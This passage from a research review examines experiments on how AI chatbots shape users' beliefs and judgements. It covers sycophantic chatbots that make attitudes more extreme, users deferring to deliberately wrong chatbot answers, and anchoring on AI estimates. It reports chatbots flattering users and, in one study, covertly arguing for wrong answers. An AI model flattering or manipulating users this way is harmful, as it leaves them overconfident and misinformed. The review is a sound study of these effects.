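Political questions are a harder test than a hypothetical tax bill because people are more invested in their politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot had instructions to validate their views, another had instructions to question them, and a third had no special instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5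 and the other three topics.

Chatbots instructed to agree with users made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots instructed to disagree did the reverse. People who had talked to an agreeable chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Users saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. Conlon and Schwardmann, discussing this work, point out that the standard models had no effect on attitudes.

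The third experiment separated facts from validation, which an agreeable chatbot usually offers together. Some versions gave facts, while others only validated or disputed what the participant said. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern. The share of supporting arguments in a chatbot's replies best predicted how much the chatbot depolarised choices, and flattery was the weakest predictor.

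### Why confirming examples mislead

A puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960 shows how accurate but one-sided information misleads people. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6, which follow a hidden rule, and try to discover the rule by testing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers increasing by two" will usually test a triple such as 8-10-12 and grow more confident when it fits. But Wason's rule was simply "increasing numbers", which 8-10-12 also fits, so the test could not have exposed the mistake. Testing 1-2-3 would have exposed it, because that triple breaks the suspected rule but fits the real one.

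Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths adapted the puzzle for chatbots in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, 557 participants saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The first triple was always 2-4-6, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the rest. Every triple in the confirming, contradicting and random versions fitted the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without presenting anything false.

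| How the chatbot chose its triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing triples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, in the last row, had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, and very few found the rule.

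An invented example shows why this can happen even to a careful reasoner. Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 20, and a user thinks that "even numbers increasing by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. If numbers can repeat, eight triples fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second. If the chatbot picks at random from the triples that fit the true rule, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 is one in eight under the first rule and one in 1,000 under the second. Seeing it makes the first rule 125 times as likely as the second, so the user can reasonably be more than 99% sure of the first rule.

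A chatbot that picks triples to match the user's guess would show one like 8-10-12 whichever rule was true. The triple is then equally likely under both rules, so it should not make the user any more confident. But a user who mistakenly assumes the chatbot drew the triple from the true rule will become more confident, even without any wishful thinking.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let d₀ be what users knew at the start, d₁ the example that the chatbot supplies and h any possible rule. If users propose each rule as often as they believe it, and the chatbot draws its example from the proposed rule, then on average

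E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Across many users, belief in each rule does not change, so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and becomes steadily more certain of it.

The experiment supports the predicted rise in confidence more strongly than the predicted failure to find the rule. Confidence differed greatly between people who saw confirming triples and those who saw contradicting ones, but the difference in how many found the rule (8.4% against 14.1%) could be chance. Discovery rates differed much more between confirming and random triples, but almost nobody would get random triples from an assistant or from their own testing. The experiment also had no control group without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot left people worse off than working alone, especially since people working alone also tend to choose confirming tests.

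A fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. That is about twice the rate for the ordinary chatbot, although so few people found the rule that the difference may be due to chance. The result is not evidence that praise alone makes the rule harder to find.

### Three weeks of conversations

People who confide in an assistant usually do so more than once. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Two of the researchers also worked on the *Science* paper. Some participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a control group had none. They discussed actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting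 sleep. Because the model tends to agree by default, the researchers used a second pass to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies.

People in the agreeable group became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so this result is tentative until it is replicated.

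In a separate experiment with 592 people, participants discussed a personal situation with a chatbot in a single conversation. Those who had talked to the agreeable version expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the situation. They were also more likely to feel that they had talked about it enough. This could affect their relationships if they then skip talking to a friend, and they would lose a chance to hear a different view. The researchers did not record whether participants skipped these conversations.

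Several other feared effects did not appear. Compared with the neutral version, three weeks with the agreeable version did not make people less intellectually humble or make them rate themselves further above the average person. Rathje and colleagues did find the second effect after brief political conversations. People who used the agreeable version were more certain of their views than users of the challenging version, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable version did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral version.

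### Do the results conflict?

Much of the conflict comes from the comparison groups. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people with opposite leanings ended up about 0.18 standard deviations further apart after using the more sycophantic of two chatbots than after using the other. From that comparison alone, they could have reported that sycophancy polarises decisions, in line with the direction of the *Science* results. Their results differ from those in *Science* only when the control group, who decided without AI, is included.

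| Study | More agreeable AI against less agreeable AI | Ordinary chatbot against no AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Surer of being right, less willing to repair | Not tested |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Opposite leanings 0.18 further apart | Opposite leanings 0.22 closer together |
| Rathje and colleagues | More extreme and more certain | No effect on attitudes |
| Batista and Griffiths | More confident in their guesses | Not tested |
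| Ibrahim and colleagues | Slightly less satisfied socially, no more inclined to blame | Not tested |

In the middle column, more agreement usually leaves people more attached to what they already thought. The last column has only two results, and in neither did an ordinary chatbot polarise people. The evidence that sycophancy influences people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they would be better off without an ordinary assistant.

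A neutral AI is an uncertain substitute for the missing control groups. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, agreement had no detectable effect on blame or perspective-taking when compared with a neutral AI, which could mean that disapproval produced much of the difference in the *Science* experiments. But Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. If they are right, comparing an agreeable AI with a neutral one understates the effect of agreement. The two papers also measured different outcomes, since a person can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

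The subject of the decision may also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects where identity or self-image is at stake. Their moral tasks showed as much depolarisation as the others, but sharing $3 with a stranger is much less personal than admitting fault to a friend. Personal investment is probably not enough by itself, though, since ordinary chatbots left attitudes on abortion and gun control unchanged in the political experiments.

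Quarrels also differ from politics and economic tasks in that the chatbot knows only what the user has told it. It can read the rules of an economic task, and it has learnt the usual arguments about gun control from its training. But it can't report what the other person in a quarrel saw or meant, and can only suggest that the user think about it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the agreeable replies made this suggestion less often than the disapproving ones. This makes personal conflict a likely place for ordinary assistants to do harm, but no experiment has yet compared using an ordinary assistant with using no AI in such conflicts.

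The difference between stated intentions and real choices probably explains less. Cheng and colleagues asked how willing people were to apologise and did not observe whether they did, whereas most decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study involved money. Intentions are easier to shift than behaviour, so the *Science* figures may overstate how much people's behaviour changes after the chat. In the three-week study, too, people's satisfaction with their social lives fell but the time they spent with others did not. Measuring intentions could make an effect look larger than it is, but it would not explain why one study found polarisation and the other found the opposite. The paid choices were also quick, with a typical prize of a few dollars.

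The best explanation for the depolarisation is that useful information outweighed the flattery. Somebody who leans towards an option has usually thought of several reasons for it and few against. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives six reasons for the option and four against, and that the user had already thought of four of the reasons for and one of the reasons against. The user learns two new reasons to go ahead and three to hold back, so a reply that mostly agrees can still weaken the user's leaning. If the chatbot gives eight reasons for, six of them familiar, and only two against, both new, the effects cancel out, which is roughly what happened with the more sycophantic version.

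The improvement in accuracy that Conlon and Schwardmann found fits this account, although they did not measure which considerations people had already thought of. Alternatively, chatbots may draw everyone towards a common view. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) paired the *Science* paper with an argument by the *Financial Times*'s data editor that AI pushes users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. That would often help on a question with a correct answer, but on a personal choice it could make users' decisions more alike without helping any of them.

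The information account also explains why the same kind of model did badly in the number puzzle. The ordinary chatbot tended to supply triples that fitted the user's guess, which gave people no reason to doubt that guess. In the political experiments, one-sided facts had a similar effect. An agreeable tone seems risky mainly when the reply leaves out what the user has overlooked. The amount of praise in a reply is therefore a poor guide to its influence, and users learn more by checking whether the reply contains anything that could have changed their mind.

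### What users prefer

Experimental results are also mixed on whether people reward agreement, which would give developers a reason to supply more of it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging versions of the same model. Asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. Those people tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the political experiments, people also preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones.

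In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, people liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this last difference was only marginally significant. The choice of model had a larger effect on usefulness ratings, with GPT-5.2 scoring 0.18 points higher than the older GPT-4o.

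These findings are compatible if people like some agreement but don't want much more. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable model with a version without the validating language, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already sycophantic model with an even more sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that developers may already have set sycophancy near the level users like best, which would give companies little commercial reason to increase or reduce it. The subject also matters, because people discussing a personal worry may want more reassurance than people estimating a tax bill.

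How much harm sycophancy can do also depends on which decisions people bring to an assistant. Before some of the tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather use a chat now or save it for a later task. People were more likely to want it for complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less likely for moral ones. They were no more likely to choose it for tasks where it polarised them. The chats also depolarised participants who used AI at least weekly more than those who used it less, although frequent users may differ from other people in many ways. But participants could choose only among the study's 30 tasks, and none was a quarrel with somebody they knew.

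## When users accept a wrong answer

Deference means adopting the model's answer with little or no checking. It is hard to observe in ordinary use because people who check a correct answer and people who copy it end up with the same answer. The difference shows only when the model is wrong, so researchers secretly control whether the assistant is right and compare its users with people who have no AI.

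### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants. Each person worked through seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models imitate human reasoning, includes a puzzle of this type that asks how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people multiply and answer 27, but a hole contains no dirt.

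Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject.

In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those with the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened it.

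Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still doing the reasoning. Their wider theory treats AI as a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) argues that this theory faces significant challenges, but the experimental results don't depend on the theory.

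The figure of 79.8% includes people who already had 27 in mind when they read the chatbot's answer, even if they had thought hard about the puzzle. It is therefore not the share of users whom the chatbot misled. Many people reach this wrong answer unaided, and the group without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. That is about 27 points on the puzzles where users opened the chatbot, assuming it had no effect when they left it closed. By this estimate, in roughly a quarter of consultations users followed wrong advice on a puzzle they would otherwise have got right. In about half, they followed it but would probably have been wrong anyway, and in the remaining fifth they rejected it.

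Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale. Some increase was reasonable because their average accuracy also rose, though only by about five points. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

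### Time pressure, rewards and trust

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit cut the accuracy of unaided answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, far more than people solved alone with unlimited time. When it was wrong, they solved 12.1%, compared with 20.4% without the limit. These people had chosen to use the chatbot, so they may differ from the rest in other ways.

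The third experiment offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback, but they still accepted more than half. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become more selective rather than just more suspicious. Because the rewards and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

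Trust in AI and reasoning ability also predicted who deferred. In the first experiment, a participant whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. A participant who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking solved more of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering somebody's trust would make them check more.

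### The break-even point

Following an adviser who is sometimes wrong can still be sensible. Shaw and Nave summarise their results as a gain of 25 points when the AI is right and a loss of 15 when it is wrong. They do not calculate how accurate it must be for access to help on average, but their figures imply an answer. If the AI is right a share p of the time, then

change in accuracy = 25p − 15(1 − p)

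This is zero when p = 15/40, or 37.5%. Access helps on average when p is higher and hurts when it is lower. The chatbot was right about half the time, so people who had it did better overall than people who worked alone, who got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

The break-even point depends on how well people do unaided. With unrounded figures, it can be worked out for the first experiment and for both groups in the third:

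| Group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Rewards and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong advice, but their break-even point was higher because they also did much better alone. They therefore had less to gain from correct advice and more to lose from wrong advice. The estimates for the third experiment are rough because each participant solved only one puzzle without AI.

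The calculation also helps distinguish sensible reliance from a failure to check. Someone who copies every answer is exactly as accurate as the AI, so they break even when the AI is as accurate as they are unaided. Someone who copies only some answers, regardless of which are right, breaks even at the same point. In all three groups, people broke even when the AI was about ten points less accurate than they were unaided, so they must have been somewhat selective, either in when they asked for help or in which answers they accepted.

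Still, they could have been far more selective. A user who spotted every wrong answer, and then did as well as they would have alone, would lose nothing from the AI's errors. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes this as the goal.

Checking an AI's answers is more useful when the AI is wrong more often. If wrong advice lowers users' accuracy by 15 points, avoiding that loss would raise their average accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI is right half the time, but by only 0.75 points when it is right 95% of the time. If checking takes effort and mistakes do little harm, it may be reasonable not to check the more accurate AI.

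The break-even accuracy is higher, however, when mistakes do more harm. If losing a correct answer to wrong advice does ten times as much harm as gaining one from good advice does good, the break-even point rises from 37.5% to 150/175, or about 86%. An assistant with the same error rate on quiz questions and drug doses can therefore be accurate enough for the first but not the second.

### Film details and "I don't know"

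In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested what happens when an assistant is far below the break-even point. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

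The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports three changes together, but they come from different parts of the research. The fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% comes from one experiment with 310 people. The rise in confidence from 30% to 76% comes from another, the only one that measured confidence. The fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% combines results from several experiments and includes only people who earned nothing extra for accuracy.

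In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for answering "I don't know."

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
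| Study 3, payment | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In Studies 2 and 3, people chose whether to ask the AI, while in Study 4 its answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines. The results were similar, so the AI's answer swayed people even when they had not asked for it.

Paying people made them ask the AI somewhat less often and, when they had access to it, answer more accurately. But it restored only a small part of their willingness to say "I don't know". In Study 3, the average paid participant with AI got about 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong. That works out to a loss of 36 cents over six questions, so they would have done better by not answering any. Without AI, the loss would have been about 3 cents.

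The confidence ratings are the clearest sign that participants with AI were overconfident. In Study 2, unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence was close to their accuracy. Those with AI rated their confidence at 76 and got 10% right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the loss of "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, since they got no feedback and weren't told how often the model failed on such questions. Someone whose assistant is usually right about films could reasonably expect it to be right about a uniform. On that view, participants misjudged how reliable this AI was, but relying on it was reasonable given what they believed.

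The fall in accuracy is harder to excuse. People without AI got about 27% of the questions right, through knowledge or lucky guesses, and people with access to it got only a third as many right. Some participants must have given up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for a wrong one. In most studies of advice between people, though, people move only partway towards a suggestion. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

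### When errors become rare

Current assistants may seldom make such mistakes. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to give wrong answers. Weatherhead and colleagues asked newer models to answer eight similar puzzles while playing the parts of 471 people with different levels of reasoning ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 15,000 answers over four runs, all of them correct, even when playing people who reason poorly. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave some tempting wrong answers, but they may have been acting their parts, so the test doesn't show how often they would mislead a real user.

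AI has also become better at answering the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered them correctly, although all three failed on the hardest, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Based on the gains from correct answers and losses from wrong ones in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people using an assistant that is right 95% of the time would be about 23 percentage points more accurate than people working alone.

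A more accurate assistant can lead users to accept fewer wrong answers even if, as is often argued, they check it less and miss a larger share of its errors. In the first Wharton experiment, users who consulted the chatbot accepted about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions, because it was wrong half the time and they followed 80% of its errors. If it were wrong once in 100 questions and they followed it every time, they would accept one. Reduced checking is more likely to outweigh the gain in accuracy when that gain is small. If an assistant's error rate fell from 20% to 10% while the share of errors that users catch fell from three-quarters to one-quarter, the number they accept would rise from 5 to 7.5 per 100 questions.

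In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each and judge the candidates' mathematical ability, which he knew from test scores. Some received recommendations from a better AI and others from a weaker one, and they knew which kind they had. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs, and their judgements were less accurate. The paper explains this with a mathematical model, which assumes that people investigate a case only when their remaining doubt outweighs the effort. A more precise AI leaves them with less doubt, so they investigate less. In the model, a perfect AI still leads to perfect decisions, so the danger comes from an AI that is good but not perfect.

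*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a similar problem with older forms of automation, in which people miss more failures when the automation becomes more reliable. This effect is known as complacency, though some researchers consider the concept controversial.

The closest test with a chatbot comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, some students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which had secret instructions to argue for a particular answer. It was right on either all or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that students were, on average, 95% confident in.

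| | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each question | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| No feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Students were much more likely to accept the assistant's first error if it had a good record, but only when feedback showed them that record. Without feedback, they trusted an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as much as one that had been right every time, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Feedback therefore protects people from a bad assistant, but it can also make them more likely to accept a good assistant's rare mistakes.

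These rates may be higher than in ordinary use because GPT-4.5 was trying to persuade, unlike an assistant that makes an honest mistake. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success, which suggests that sycophancy can make deference more likely. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students answered questions they were unsure about. Their average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

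Jones and colleagues point out that users rarely get prompt, clear feedback on the answers to everyday questions. People mostly ask about things they don't already know, and the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and have many causes. Users may therefore have little idea how reliable their assistant is on a particular kind of question, even after months of using it.

Expertise helps only partly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the errors the researchers had planted. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made about a quarter of the ratings wrong. The experts flagged 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. If only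 one rating in 100 were wrong, the same rates would produce more than 20 false alarms for every error caught, which would give even careful reviewers a reason to stop checking.

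## How the first suggestion pulls later judgement

Someone who rejects an AI's answer may still end up closer to it than if they had not seen it. Psychologists first demonstrated this effect, called anchoring, with numbers that were clearly not advice.

### A number from a wheel

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. The wheel stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who had seen 10 and 45 for people who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

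Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number in front of them, move in the direction that seems right and stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later found support for this explanation when people come up with the starting point themselves. When asked what year George Washington became president, many Americans start at 1776, know this is too early, and move forward until they reach a year that seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, and people adjust less when they are slightly drunk or have to remember a string of digits.

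Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different account, selective recall, in which people judge whether a number could be right by looking for facts that support it. Those facts then come to mind more easily when they make their estimate. In one of their experiments, people considered whether Germany's average temperature was above or below either 20°C or 5°C. They recognised words associated with summer faster after considering 20°C, and words associated with winter faster after considering 5°C.

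Insufficient adjustment and selective recall probably both occur, but they suggest different dangers in using an assistant. Insufficient adjustment would keep a tired or hurried user closer to the model's figure. Thinking for longer may not help with selective recall, because the user may only think of more reasons why the figure is right, and an assistant usually supplies such reasons with its answer.

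Selective recall should also make a number matter more when people see it before the relevant facts. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested this with 289 people and eight questions, such as the length of the Nile. When an implausible number came before some background information, the average estimate was 51% of the way from that number to the truth. When the number came afterwards, the average was 68% of the way. This support is only tentative, because the paper reports a standardised effect of 0.52, but its averages and standard deviations imply nearly 0.8.

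### When a high advice weight is reasonable

Moving an estimate towards a number from a wheel is a mistake, because the number is unrelated to the United Nations. An AI's estimate normally contains some information, so moving halfway towards it or further can be sensible. We therefore can't tell from a high weight on the AI's estimate alone whether the person was biased or sensibly used good advice.

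Researchers need to compare the weight people give advice with how good the advice was. They can use plainly irrelevant advice, as Tversky and Kahneman did, or check whether people give less weight to worse advice. With the second method, though, people may have no way of knowing which advice is worse.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues shows how hard this comparison can be. Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. Counting every cell would take too long, so they judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

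Twenty-eight experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage in 20 images without help. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with a specialised image-recognition model's estimate beside them. The display also marked the cells the model had detected. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a working model instead of inventing its errors, and it was highly accurate on about half of the images.

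With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. To measure the pull, Rosbach and colleagues fitted this equation:

final estimate = β₀ + β₁ × (own first estimate) + β₂ × (AI's estimate)

The model also allows for each person's general tendency to guess high or low. If β₀ is close to zero and β₁ and β₂ add up to about one, the final estimate is a weighted average of the person's first estimate and the AI's, and β₂ is the advice weight. Unlike the usual ratio, this method still works when the first estimate equals the AI's.

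| Assessments | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 560 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Without countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the expert | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight of 0.44 as moderate anchoring that time pressure strengthened. Earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure has this effect. The last two rows show that the experts moved towards the AI whether its advice would have helped or harmed, but they gave much less weight to the harmful advice, so they did not follow the AI blindly. The AI was closer to the truth in 297 cases and further from it in 234, so a weight near 0.5 would have been reasonable for someone who could not tell good advice from bad.

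A more basic problem is that an expert's estimates vary from one look to the next, even without AI. Suppose 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. An expert first estimates 50%, and the AI estimates 30%. Two weeks later the expert looks again, ignores the AI and estimates 40%. The advice weight is 0.5, although the AI had no influence.

The regression has the same weakness. The AI's figure contains information about the true percentage, so it helps to predict any competent second estimate, even one by somebody who never saw it. If the experts' errors in the two rounds were unrelated, and the AI was about as accurate as they were, both coefficients would be near 0.5 without any anchoring. A fresh second estimate would also tend to be closer to whichever earlier figure was more accurate, as in the last two rows of the table. The experts' hurried first estimates were less accurate, so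 they would predict the second estimates less well, which could explain some of the apparent effect of time pressure.

An expert who misjudges an image once will probably misjudge it in a similar way again, which would increase the weight on their own estimate. Some of the 0.44 is therefore likely to be real influence, as the fall in average error also suggests. But nobody repeated the task without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the movement the AI caused.

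Errors matter most to patients when they change a decision. One common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assessments, experts followed the AI and moved their estimate across that threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 38. The harmful changes made up about 7% of all assessments, both with and without the countdown. Their average error was larger with the countdown (28 points against 19), although each figure comes from only 19 cases. Experts could also have made some of these changes just by taking a second look, without the AI's influence.

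More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. For this comparison, though, Rosbach and colleagues used a measure that counts any change in an estimate, whether towards the AI's figure or away from it. Experienced pathologists may therefore have scored lower partly because their estimates varied less between rounds.

### Early and late ideas

Ideas can anchor people, just as numbers can. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Momentum Transfer*, asked 247 people to propose ways of reducing plastic pollution in cities. Participants wrote for five to seven minutes, then spent a second round of the same length refining their ideas or developing new ones. Some saw two or three suggestions from GPT-4 at the start, some saw them only at the start of the second round, and a control group never saw them. The suggestions appeared under the heading "AI-generated ideas" or "Ideas from others".

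Three experts rated the final proposals on seven-point scales. People who saw suggestions early scored highest, averaging 6.01 when the suggestions had the AI label, compared with 4.94 in the control group. Those who saw them late scored in between. The groups differed in novelty and usefulness, but not significantly in originality.

Fan and colleagues also used embeddings to measure how far each text was from the suggestions. The average distance was 0.59 for people who saw labelled suggestions early and 0.84 for the control group. One participant who saw them early described building on the AI's idea rather than starting from nothing.

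The late suggestions prompted participants to change direction, which the researchers call a pivot and associate with more divergent thinking. One participant already had a plan, then saw a suggestion and realised there was a completely different angle. Participants explored more widely than they would have alone, but in the direction of the AI's suggestions. The measured distance between their texts and those suggestions fell by up to 0.23 between the two rounds.

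Timing also seems to have mattered less than the label. Across both timings, the average distance was 0.61 with the AI label and 0.73 without it. The early group averaged 0.59, so people who saw labelled suggestions late must have averaged about 0.63. Their final texts were almost as close to the AI's ideas as those of people who had seen the suggestions from the start, but the late group had a first draft of their own to return to.

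It is not clear why the label had such a large effect, especially since 64% of people in the unlabelled groups suspected that the ideas came from an AI. The phrase "Ideas from others" may have made copying feel less acceptable. A general measure of trust in AI did not predict how much people benefited from the suggestions.

### Correcting a suggestion

Many jobs now involve checking an AI's output, so people see its suggestion before they start to think. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

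The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. People who first saw three wrong figures judged the remaining seven no differently, contrary to what we would expect if first impressions of an adviser anchored people's opinion of it. However, people did not learn whether their answers were right, so many may not have realised that the AI had started badly. This matches the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which an assistant's record mattered only when students received feedback.

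Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong rejected slightly fewer figures than those who only had to mark it. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The insufficient adjustment account would predict some reluctance to depart from a suggestion when doing so takes effort, but people may also have been less willing to reject a figure without a better one to offer. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect.

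The type of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of typos, such as two digits in the wrong order, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so these rates don't show how much the suggestions misled people. Someone who misunderstood a rule might have picked the same wrong figure without a suggestion.

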